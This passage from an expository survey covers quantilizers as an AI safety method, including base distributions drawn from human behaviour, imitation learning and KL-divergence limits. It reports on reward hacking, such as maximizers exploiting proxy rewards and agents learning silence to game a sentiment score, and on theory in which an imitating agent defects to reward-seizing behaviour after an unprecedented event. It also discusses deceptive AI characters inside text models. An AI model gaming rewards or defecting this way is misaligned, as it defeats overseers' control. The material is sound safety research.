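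*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to harmful answers. It steers a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, then uses that version to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Plain sampling would usually find no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by changing a model's weights to make the event more likely. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events with probabilities below 10^−7, in the settings where they could best verify the answers, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. At 800 times the efficiency, a task that needs 300 million plain draws would take only as much computing as 375,000 of them.

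The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small language model, 95 per cent of repeated estimates for these events fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth on average (a factor of about 16). To be confident that a rate was below 10^−8, designers would want an estimate below about 6 × 10^−10. An estimate of exactly zero might be uninformative, because some methods return zero when their search fails to find any input that triggers the event, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

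These methods also need a model whose output probabilities a computer can calculate, and an event that a program can test for. They could help when γ is a language model and the designers fear something specific, such as a command that deletes a database. They don't work on people, because a computer can't calculate a person's probabilities. They also don't work for a catastrophe that nobody has described, whereas one of the main attractions of the k/q bound is that it covers failures nobody has thought of.

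### Enough good actions to choose from

The base distribution γ must be safe, but it must also produce good actions often enough for the quantilizer to find them, a requirement known as coverage. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a γ that always does nothing has no hidden cost. If γ gives good actions a total probability of g, q can't be much larger than g, or most of the actions the quantilizer picks will be mediocre. When q equals g, the risk of catastrophe is at most ε/g, where ε is the chance of a catastrophe under γ. Catastrophes must therefore be rare compared with good actions, not just rare overall.

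Suppose γ yields a good plan one time in a hundred and a catastrophic one time in a million. With q at 0.01, the limit on the risk of catastrophe is one in 10,000. The designers want a safer γ, so they change it to do nothing 99 per cent of the time and otherwise behave as before. Catastrophes now come up only one time in 100 million. But good plans come up only one time in 10,000, so q has to fall to 0.0001, and the limit on risk is still one in 10,000. The new quantilizer chooses among the same plans as the old one and needs a hundred times as many draws.

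To make progress, designers have to remove dangerous actions from the base distribution γ while keeping the good ones. The simplest way to make γ safer is to keep it close to familiar behaviour, but this tends to remove both kinds. Jermyn observes that a model imitating a good person is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under γ.

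The same ratio matters in the bound that Everitt and colleagues prove for an agent with a faulty reward signal. Their bound depends on the fraction of states that seem to offer a high reward but are corrupt, out of all the states that seem to offer one. A world with very few corrupt states can still be dangerous if uncorrupted high-reward states are just as rare.

Poor coverage also reduces a quantilizer's performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, predicts a significant loss because a quantilizer limits all of an agent's planning and execution. It therefore does not expect the gain in safety to be worth the lost performance. This assessment seems right for tasks that need plans people almost never produce, but it is less convincing for tasks people already do well, where the top tenth of their attempts may be nearly as good as the best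 possible plan.

### Trusting a distribution without writing it down

These requirements are demanding, but getting the utility function right is harder. A maximizer takes whichever action scores highest, and designers usually can't predict which one that will be, so U has to be nearly right for every action the search might reach. A quantilizer only needs U's overestimates to be small on average across γ. *Embedded Agency* compares γ to a large heap of apples containing one rotten one. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected any of them. Similarly, designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it.

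Designers also don't have to be able to describe γ. They can judge how safe it is by drawing actions from it and seeing what happens. Somebody still has to recognize harm, but recognizing harm in an actual case is usually easier than defining it for every possible case.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives this reply some formal support. It considers a very capable system that maximizes a score for outcomes, and derives the minimum information about the designers' preferences that the score must contain for the system to be safe. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designers would have to list, since any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's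 software, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

Simple or random behaviour, on the other hand, is safe under their assumptions. They imagine a coding agent that works on the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to get a change accepted. A very capable agent that maximized a score based on the number of outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and so risk a huge blackout.

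Marklund and colleagues then prove that a score with very little information can still improve on the safe baseline, as long as a penalty keeps the system close enough to that baseline. This kind of help is the purpose of γ. But they prove only that a suitable score and penalty exist, and the improvement may be tiny. Their baseline, which they compare to an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor, also has almost no coverage.

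The result about information depends on strong assumptions. In the basic version, designers who learn that one outcome is bad learn nothing about similar outcomes. A second version lets them generalize within groups of outcomes but not between groups. The amount of information required can also be small enough to pose no obstacle. Suppose that outcomes have values from −1 to 1, that the safety threshold is 0.5, that systems with arbitrary goals achieve about 0.01, and that any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The formula gives a minimum of about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. If the chance were one in 10^15, the minimum would be about 300 terabytes.

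The case for observing γ is strongest when the harm is fairly common and easy to recognize. If designers can accept a 1 per cent risk of a failed order and use a q of 0.1, γ can fail at most once in a thousand draws. About 3,000 draws without a failure would show this with 95 per cent confidence, and a small team could check that many.

An experiment in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that measuring a score's average error is much easier than correcting the score. A language model answered 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer to each, and it gave the wrong answer 3.1 per cent of the time. A copy of the model, instructed to reward agreement with the user, supplied the score. Optimizing for this score raised the error rate to 37.7 per cent.

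The researchers then tried to repair the score by correcting it for a sample of answers. When they drew 256 answers from the original model, optimization still produced an error rate above 33 per cent, because most of the sampled answers were already right. When they drew 256 from a distribution that favoured the answers optimization was likely to exploit, the error rate fell to 2.1 per cent. Finding every overrated answer took more than 14,000 draws from the original model but about 450 from the targeted distribution.

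For a quantilizer, though, the designers would not have to find the wrong answers that the score favours. About eight of the 256 ordinary draws would be wrong, which would show that the original model errs roughly 3 per cent of the time. They could then calculate that a 0.1-quantilizer might err up to about 31 per cent of the time, and decide that 0.1 was too narrow.

Smaller samples can miss the problem. In a second experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a model to write notes on medical consultations. The score encouraged the model to invent vital signs, such as blood pressure, because it rewarded notes that recorded them. Before training, 1.6 per cent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers revised the scoring instructions using eight notes drawn from the original model, with another AI model standing in for expert reviewers. After training on the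 revised score, the figure rose to 19.8 per cent. When they used eight targeted notes instead, it fell to 1.0 per cent. At the original rate, eight ordinary notes have only about a 12 per cent chance of including even one with three or more invented vital signs.

A catastrophe rate of 10^−8 is more than a million times lower than that, so no practical number of ordinary draws is likely to include a catastrophe. To claim such a low rate, designers need other evidence, such as a very long record of people acting in similar situations or a reason to think the catastrophic action is impossible under γ.

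## Human behaviour as the base distribution

The usual proposal is to base γ on human behaviour. MIRI describes the resulting quantilizer as a compromise between a person and a maximizer. The score would push it towards better results than the person usually gets, while γ would keep its methods safer and more predictable than a maximizer's.

Human behaviour is useful as a base distribution partly because records of it already exist. To rule out very rare catastrophes, designers may need about 300 million draws without one, which is too many to collect in a test. But if 100,000 bank clerks each process 20 payments a day, they process 500 million in a working year, and the banks already count the frauds and errors.

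Human behaviour also follows unwritten rules. A person told to fetch coffee doesn't push other customers aside, even though the instruction doesn't mention them. *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how machines could learn correct behaviour, says that human behaviour contains a lot of information about norms, but that learning the behaviour is not enough to learn the norms. Traffic records, for example, show that most drivers stop at red lights, but the frequencies alone don't show that the few who don't stop are in the wrong.

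A quantilizer can follow a human norm without understanding it, as long as people rarely break it. If people break the norm in a fraction v of their actions, a q-quantilizer breaks it in at most v/q of its own. At q = 0.1, a norm that people break one time in 1,000 is broken at most one time in 100. If people break it one time in ten, the bound rises to 100% and guarantees nothing. The quantilizer is more likely to break such a norm when following it lowers the score. For example, if nine salespeople in ten warn customers about a product's risks, and the warning loses sales, a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks their pitches by sales may copy only the pitches without a warning.

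The same calculation supports the hope that a quantilizer will avoid the worst disasters. If a one-in-a-million quantilizer is certain to cause some disaster, the people it draws from must cause it at least one time in a million. For a routine task, that requirement may well rule out anything terrible. The calculation is less reassuring if γ covers everyone, because one in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000 people.

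### Which people, and in which situations

Designers have to decide whose behaviour to include in the base distribution. Suppose a delivery firm records 100 drivers, five of whom speed, and ranks the recordings by delivery time. If those five are also the fastest, a 0.05-quantilizer copies only them. The firm could leave them out, but it would first have to identify them, and it would then have fewer recordings. If it kept only its most cautious drivers, the recordings might not show how to get through a snowstorm.

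Even a trustworthy person's record covers only the situations that person has faced. Suppose one in a million of a person's actions does serious harm, and one in a million is taken while they have sole control of a power station. Those rates are compatible with every harmful action taking place at the power station. In general, if a person's actions have an average hidden cost of k, the average within a situation that accounts for a share p of those actions can be as high as k/p. Quantilizing there, by sampling from the top fraction q of actions, can raise it to k/(pq).

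Carey makes a similar point about language models in a short forum note. A model that continues a prompt as a person would can count as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written that prompt. If that probability is one in a trillion, the bound on expected cost from the general record of human writing is no tighter than a trillion times k.

An action that is safe when a person takes it may be unsafe when a machine repeats it. A person who writes to a government office to request a document does no harm, but a machine that sends the same letter 100,000 times a day could bring the office to a halt. The proof of the k/q bound assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it, and here the harm depends on how many copies the machine sends.

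Speed matters even when repetition doesn't make each action more harmful. If people cause a serious accident once in a billion actions, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 100 million. A person taking 50 such actions a day would need about 5,500 years to reach 100 million, while a machine taking a million a day would need 100 days.

If designers treated the machine's whole day as a single action and quantilized that, the base distribution γ would have to describe how people spend a day on which they send 100,000 letters, and there is no record of such days. People also put off decisions, mention them to colleagues and lose interest, so they abandon some bad plans before doing any damage. The record of human behaviour partly reflects these interruptions, which a machine that carries out a plan within a second doesn't have.

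### When the person is too predictable

A quantilizer needs some variety in γ, or it has nothing to select among. In an online discussion of Taylor's paper, a reader asked where this variety would come from if a machine-learning system supplied γ by predicting people. A very good predictor might put nearly all its probability on one action. A poor predictor would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would reflect the algorithm's flaws more than the person's habits.

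Suppose the predictor gives the person's usual plan a probability of 99.9 per cent, and every other plan scores higher. A 0.1-quantilizer still takes the usual plan 99 per cent of the time. At q = 0.001 it never takes the usual plan, but it then chooses only from the remaining 0.1 per cent of the probability, much of which may be prediction error. The person's good record is no reason to trust plans that the predictor wrongly attributes to them.

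The person who replied had no great answer but suggested a direction. When people don't follow a plan, it is often because they never thought of it, not because they judged it bad. The predictor could therefore vary the starting conditions of the person it is predicting and collect the resulting actions. For example, it might present a list of options in different orders, make the room slightly warmer or colder, or suppose that the person had just thought of a random word.

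Randomly reordering a list of plans can work well as a way to vary a person's choices. Suppose a person reads down a list of 50 plans, ten of them acceptable, and takes the first acceptable one. Over many random orders, the person picks each acceptable plan about a tenth of the time and never picks the other 40. A 0.1-quantilizer using this base distribution then takes the acceptable plan with the highest score. But the method produces the least variety from the most careful people, who may read the whole list before choosing and pick the same plan every time.

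According to the reply, changing the conditions can also make decisions worse, though most cases would probably be fine. A person deciding whether to wear a jacket, for example, will choose worse if given a false temperature. But this example points to a general problem. People's actions are often safe because they suit the facts, so a distribution that ignores the facts can lose that safety.

Suppose a bridge is open on half of all days. A driver takes it on those days and takes a longer road on the others. A predictor without information about whether the bridge is open gives each route a probability of one half. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks routes by their usual speed then chooses the bridge every day, including the days when it is closed. The driver has a perfect record because the driver takes the bridge only when it is open. Hiding facts from the predictor, or giving it false ones,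 creates variety by removing this link between the action and the circumstances. Designers who do this need new evidence that the resulting distribution is safe.

The reader had also considered having the person act unpredictably on purpose, but did not see how anyone would do that. The person could write down ten plans they would be willing to carry out, then roll a ten-sided die to choose one. They would still know the facts, and the quantilizer would have ten real options. But the person has probably thought less about the tenth plan than the first, and their ordinary record includes few plans of that kind. Another suggestion in the discussion was to weight actions by their impact on the world, which would avoid having to model people.

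The problem is smaller for long plans, because small uncertainties multiply. If a predictor assigns 99 per cent probability to the most likely option at each of 1,000 steps, the most likely complete sequence has a probability of only about one in 23,000. A quantilizer over whole sequences therefore has many to choose from, but few may be of value. If the unlikely steps are mostly typing errors, the sequences will contain different errors but no new ideas.

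### The harm that people do

People sometimes cause great harm, and a quantilizer can make harmful actions up to 1/q times as common. This worst case doesn't require any unusual link between the score and the harm. Suppose one plan in 100 comes from a highly able person and, independently, one in 10,000 comes from someone who wants to do damage. If only a person with both traits can cause a catastrophe, catastrophic plans come up one time in a million under the base distribution γ.

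If U rewards ability and ignores motives, a 0.01-quantilizer draws only from the plans of the highly able. One in 10,000 of those people is malicious, so the risk of catastrophe is 100 times what it was under γ, the most the bound allows. Catastrophes were rare under γ because few people were both highly able and malicious, and the quantilizer removed everyone who wasn't highly able. This is one way a narrower quantile could pick out more able and so more dangerous people, as Jermyn complains in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*.

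Employers take a similar risk when they hire. If a firm hires the 1 per cent of applicants who do best on a sales test, the rate of fraud among those hired can be up to 100 times the rate among all applicants. Most firms accept this because skill at selling probably has little to do with honesty, and because they can audit the accounts and dismiss people. Designers could supervise a quantilizer in the same way. But auditors can catch a dishonest salesperson partly because they understand the job at least as well as the salesperson does, and designers may not understand a task as well as a very capable machine does.

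Whether a multiple of the human error rate is acceptable depends on the task. If clerks mistype one record in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer mistypes at most one in 100, and a second check can catch most of those. If engineers approve a fatally weak bridge once in 100,000 designs, a 0.1-quantilizer could do so up to once in 10,000, which is probably too often. The quantilizer's developers might then choose a q of 0.5, which at most doubles the human rate, and accept a smaller improvement in the bridge designs.

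### Results that people would not reach

A quantilizer that stays close to human behaviour also gives up results that people almost never achieve. The problem is most severe for plain imitation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which proposes using AI systems to predict what people would write under chosen conditions, says there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. It argues that a predictor could do better by predicting people more capable than any in its training data, but only up to the limit of what a conceivable person could do.

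A quantilizer based on human behaviour repeats people's best work more often than they do, but their best work may not be good enough. Suppose mathematicians have made 50,000 independent attempts at a proof and all have failed. We could then be 95 per cent confident that an attempt succeeds less than about once in 17,000 tries. To find the proof reliably, a quantilizer would need a q below that success rate, so its limit on cost would be more than about 17,000 times k. If no mathematician would ever think of the proof, no value of q would be small enough.

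However, some extraordinary results consist of ordinary steps. Chess programs beat people partly by playing moves that many people would judge bad, but a program that played only moves people recognize as good might still beat everyone, because no person finds the best such move every time. Suppose people find it 30 per cent of the time. If the score is accurate, a program that 0.3-quantilizes each move will always find it. A person would find it 40 times in a row only about once in 10^21 games, so the program plays far better than people while making only human moves.

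By the same calculation, the limit on the expected harm from a whole game is about 10^21 times the expected harm from human play, because the ratios for separate moves multiply. This weak limit doesn't matter in chess, where the worst outcome is a lost game. But a program that ran a company in the same way could reach results, good or bad, that no manager had ever reached, through a series of decisions that each looked normal.

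Staying close to human behaviour can even stop an AI from doing things it already does well. The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. When it imitates a person filling in the grid, it usually fails, so a quantilizer based on the imitation will rarely succeed either. If the imitation gets each of 50 empty squares right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the puzzle about once in 70,000 attempts, and the quantilizer would need a q of about 0.000014 to solve it reliably.

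People's abilities can also grow. If they learned from the quantilizer's better plans, the next γ would give those plans higher probability, and the same q would produce better plans. Quantilizing would then improve only as fast as human skill. But people with new skills can also do new kinds of harm, so designers would need a new record of their behaviour before relying on the old value of k.

### Carey's experiments with recorded play

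Carey compared quantilizers with maximizers and imitators in three simulated tasks, which were also an early test of quantilizing on human behaviour. The earlier grid experiments by Everitt and colleagues used no data from people. The table shows how the proxy and the true reward differed in each of Carey's tasks.

| Task | Recordings | Proxy reward | True reward | How the maximizer exploited the proxy |
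|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right at each step | −1 per step until the car finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time spent hopping plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

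In two of the tasks, the human data came from only one or two people. The experimenter played all the Mountain Car games, and Carey and a student volunteer made the Hopper recordings in about four hours. (Carey's separate counts for the two of them, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 100 less than the stated total of 3,835.) The pinball games came from an existing collection of people's Atari play.

Carey ranked whole recordings, not single moves, by their proxy reward. The maximizers used a different standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for each task. The paper's text gives the values of q as 0.125 to 0.5, but the results caption lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds. The caption is probably right, because the text also discusses a result at 0.01.

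The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong, because plain imitation was one of the baselines and the quantilizers clearly beat it only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they beat maximizers because they stayed close to human play, and selecting the highest-scoring recordings didn't increase their advantage.

Hopper suited quantilizing because the faulty proxy was still informative about human play. Players who leaned further forward tended to hop better, even though an agent that optimized only for leaning would fall over. Most attempts also probably ended in a quick fall, since the several thousand recordings total four hours, or only a few seconds each. The top 1 per cent, about 38 recordings, could therefore be much better than the average.

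In Mountain Car, a smaller q raised the proxy reward but didn't improve the true one, probably because the proxy gives reward for every step the car spends on the right. A driver who lingers there can score higher than one who goes straight to the finish, so selecting by the proxy may have favoured slower drives.

The theoretical guarantee covered only Video Pinball, and it set a minimum without ensuring a gain over imitation, which also requires the selection to raise U. In Video Pinball, the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, so the quantilizers didn't reliably improve even the score they were selecting for.

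The networks probably had too few recordings to learn from the screen images what made the best games good. Some of the high scores may also have come from lucky bounces, which a network can't copy. In the theory, U is an action's expected score, so luck averages out, but Carey ranked games by their actual scores.

The successful Hopper agent departed from the theory in another way. Players used six keys to push each of three joints forwards or backwards, or left it alone, which allowed 27 combinations. The trained agent applied its prediction of the players' average push on each joint, instead of drawing one of these combinations at random. If players pushed a joint forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the agent would leave it alone, which none of them had done. A true quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under γ, so the 1/q cap doesn't apply to the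 agent that produced Carey's best result.

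## Learned imitators in place of the trusted humans

People can't supply a quantilizer with thousands of sample actions a day, so in practice its base distribution γ comes from an imitator, a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. The k/q bound then depends on the average hidden cost of the imitator's actions, not the people's. A long record of safe human behaviour supports the bound only if the imitator copies those people closely enough.

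Small errors in an imitator can greatly raise the limit on a quantilizer's average hidden cost. Suppose a careful trading office's plans have an average hidden cost of 1. An imitator copies the office 99.9 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it produces a plan that nobody there would consider, with a hidden cost of 10,000. The imitator's average hidden cost is about 11, so the limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's average hidden cost is about 110 instead of 10. A reviewer who read 100 of the imitator's plans would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of the bad ones.

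### Two directions of divergence

Developers usually train an imitator by raising the probability it gives to the actions in the record. If τ is the trusted policy and γ is the imitator, this training reduces the divergence KL(τ‖γ), which is an average over the actions the trusted people take. The divergence is large if the imitator rules out something they do, but it hardly changes if the imitator gives a little probability to actions they never take. The imitator of the trading office scores almost perfectly, with a divergence of about 0.001 nats.

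Safety depends on KL(P‖τ), where P is the policy that finally acts and τ is the trusted humans' policy. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL(P‖τ) can be large even when P and τ each diverge only slightly from the imitator. This can happen because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality.

The proof uses a coin example in which the trusted policy never produces heads, while the imitator and the final policy both produce heads 1 per cent of the time. The final policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the trusted policy's divergence from the imitator is about 0.01 nats. Yet the final policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the trusted policy never produces heads and the final policy sometimes does. If heads stands for starting a market panic, the final policy starts one on average once every hundred decisions, which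 the trusted people never do.

The designers may not know how large KL(τ‖γ) is, because the training loss is the sum of that divergence and the unpredictability of the people's actions. A loss of 2 nats per action could come from a perfect model of unpredictable people or a poor model of more predictable ones.

### Simple behaviour after an unprecedented event

More data will not always fix this problem. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that in new situations, even an ideal learner can fail to lower the probability it gives to things that people never do.

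Their ideal imitator considers every computer program that could predict a person's next action from the history so far. Each program starts with a weight, and every extra bit of length halves it. As the imitator observes people, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well, and its own prediction is the weighted average. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly. The argument then runs as follows:

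1. Take any program that predicts people. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time, and afterwards predicts whatever actions achieve a nearly maximal score under U.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe E, U and the target score, and add a short search procedure. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first's.
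3. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no record of human behaviour can change their relative weights.
4. The same construction works for every program on the list. When E happens, the programs that switch to high-scoring behaviour therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The imitator must then give any sequence of near-optimal actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a near-optimal policy gives it. An agent that adopts this policy after E has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

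The amount of training data doesn't appear in this limit. More data matters only because E must be an event that has never happened before, and more data leaves fewer simple events that qualify. But some events that no record will ever include are very simple to describe, such as "The clock reaches step 10^100". Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions however much data their developers collect.

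The agent can wait for an unprecedented event before acting on this. Imitating people in the meantime adds no divergence, so the agent can then use its whole allowance on the switch.

The theorem proves that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it or that it would be harmful. To conclude that the agent is dangerous, one must also accept that a nearly maximal score requires dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think this plausible for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward and keep people from taking it back. Δ may also be large. If describing the event, the score and the target takes 1,000 bits, the limit is about 690 nats, and an allowance of 20 nats might still rule the policy out.

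### An agent that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that is now well behind the best. The base version only predicts text. It wrote a student's messages in a conversation with a teacher, and an agent built on the same model wrote the teacher's messages. After each student message, a small program rated how positive the message sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

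They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with a strict limit on the total KL divergence from the base model over a whole conversation. They had first tried a fixed penalty per token, but once an agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They kept three agents limited to 10 nats and three limited to 20, and discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned much less than the others.

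The agents learned to send empty messages. When the student's reply was also empty, the program rated it as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges into each conversation. The 10-nat agents' allowance was too small for that switch, and they did not always get an empty reply, but they still used most of their allowance trying to get one.

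Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After that, the transcript showed two people saying nothing, and the base model predicted more of the same, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agents more often, although the average divergence per token had fallen. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent is behaving normally.

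GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, chose the base model's conversations over those of the 20-nat agents 89 per cent of the time and over those of the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents had moved further from real people than from the model. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to making something about 22,000 times as likely. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". Their guess is reasonable, but they did not count real conversations, and web text may include enough broken transcripts to make blank turns more common than they suppose.

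The experiment supports only part of the theory, namely that an optimizer can push a predictive model into a simple pattern and that the model will then continue the pattern. It doesn't show that high-scoring behaviour is usually simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because silence would have been simple whatever the reward. Nor does it show dangerous behaviour, since the silence was only rude.

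### What carries over to a quantilizer

Cohen and colleagues studied agents with a limit on KL divergence, but a quantilizer has a stricter limit. Let δ be the total probability the imitator gives to actions the trusted people never take. As with catastrophes, a q-quantilizer takes such actions with probability at most δ/q. The table compares a 0.1-quantilizer with an agent that may diverge from the same imitator by up to 2.3 nats, which is the quantilizer's divergence.

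| δ, the imitator's probability | Most a 0.1-quantilizer can give | Most the KL-limited agent can give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 10^11 | 9.5% |

So the theorem is much less damaging to a quantilizer. If Δ is 40 bits, the theorem requires the imitator to give near-optimal behaviour a probability δ of at least about 10^−12. If δ is close to that minimum, a moderate quantilizer would still almost never choose such behaviour. But δ may be far larger.

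Training usually minimises KL(τ‖γ), and this direction of the divergence also helps a quantilizer. Because δ is the probability that γ gives to actions people never take, KL(τ‖γ) is at least −ln(1 − δ), which is at least δ. So if training reduces the divergence to 0.001 nats, δ is at most 0.001, and the probability that a 0.1-quantilizer does something no trusted person would do is at most 1 per cent.

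This protection is weaker for long outputs, because divergences add up. An imitator that is off by only 0.01 nats per token is off by 10 nats over a plan of 1,000 tokens. δ can then be almost 1, so the argument guarantees almost nothing. The divergence is also an average over situations that people have already met, and it may be much larger in new ones.

A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can get stuck in the same way as the silent teachers. Suppose an imitator sends an empty message with a probability of 1 per cent in a normal conversation, 10 per cent after one empty message and 50 per cent after two. Starting from a normal conversation, it sends three empty messages in a row about once in 2,000 attempts. If empty messages score highest, a program that 0.1-quantilizes each message has a 10 per cent chance of sending its first empty message at each step, and after that it sends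 only empty messages. It has an 88 per cent chance of falling permanently silent within 20 messages. A program that 0.1-quantilized the whole conversation would fall silent at most ten times as often as the imitator.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) propose a more cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses, so it can give an action some probability even if only a few of them do. Theirs instead gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it.

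Their imitator ranks its hypotheses about the person by weight and keeps a shortlist. A hypothesis stays on the list if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a very small number that the designers choose. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the list gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

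For example, suppose one hypothesis predicts that a driver turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If a correct hypothesis on the shortlist gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own, even if every other hypothesis allows it.

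As long as the correct hypothesis stays on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that any policy close to the cautious imitator in KL divergence is at least as close to the trusted people. The same fact restores the quantilizer's guarantee. If the quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, it also makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the people do. For the actions the quantilizer chooses itself, k can therefore again be the people's average hidden cost.

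The quantilizer may then have to ask for help often. If the imitator's probabilities of acting add up to only 0.05, a 0.1-quantilizer can act at most half the time without exceeding its cap, and must ask for help the rest of the time.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the correct hypothesis has starting weight w, the chance that it ever drops off the shortlist is at most α/w. They also prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help is finite over all time, so requests become rare, though they may never stop. And if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. These results hold even for tasks that never restart. Earlier theory covered only tasks that restart after each attempt, like a driving game that supplies a new car after every crash.

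They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching the mix of restaurants they like. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, a client wanted a restaurant in about three-eighths of the steps. The imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4 per cent of those requests. No client left in any of 20 runs.

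The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. With α at 10^−14, as in the example, and equal starting weights, the chance of losing the correct hypothesis is at most about five in a billion, but the limit on the sum of the cubed asking probabilities is about 2 × 10^50. The limit on bad events is even weaker. Over the example's 32,768 steps, it gives no protection unless the event would have a probability below about e^(−6 × 10^19) if the person were acting. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

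The guarantees also require one of the hypotheses to describe the person correctly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always be wrong in some way. They hope that including a good approximation would be enough, but they haven't proved it.

The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute anything close to this imitator for a realistic task. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the shortlist with a group of separately trained models and using the lowest of their predictions. They would hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every hypothesis that matters. Models trained on the same records may well share a blind spot, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

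Readers of Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong had a different objection, that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do what people can't. Another reader replied that judging rewards in new situations is no easier than judging what is normal in them. One of the objectors disagreed, saying that people can confidently reward a win at chess or a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps that led to it. This seems right for goals that are easy to check. But rewarding results in this way is also how U comes to reward harmful steps, which are the reason for having γ. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best that an AI could achieve.

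Another reader compared the silent teachers to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. The reader suggested checking whether an output looks normal at several scales, such as word by word and in summary. A conversation in which the teacher never speaks would look strange in summary even if each blank line looked likely.

### Unlikely characters in a text model

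In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers a language model trained on human writing as the source of γ. The designers would write a prompt that describes a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and the model would continue it with that person's plan. Even a single draw can go wrong, because the prompt also fits a bad person who considers themselves good.

Selecting the best of many draws adds another danger. Jermyn points out that the model's less likely outputs may not come from a human character at all. The plan might be what the model expects from a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and kind biologist. If one plan in 10,000 comes from such a character, and those plans look the most impressive, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses such a plan 1 per cent of the time, and a 0.0001-quantilizer always does.

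A reply to Jermyn's post suggested asking the model only for the work of a fairly good biologist, then continuing to train it on its own outputs so that what counts as fairly good work would gradually rise. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for superhuman work directly, but not very comforting, because gradual steps could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system.

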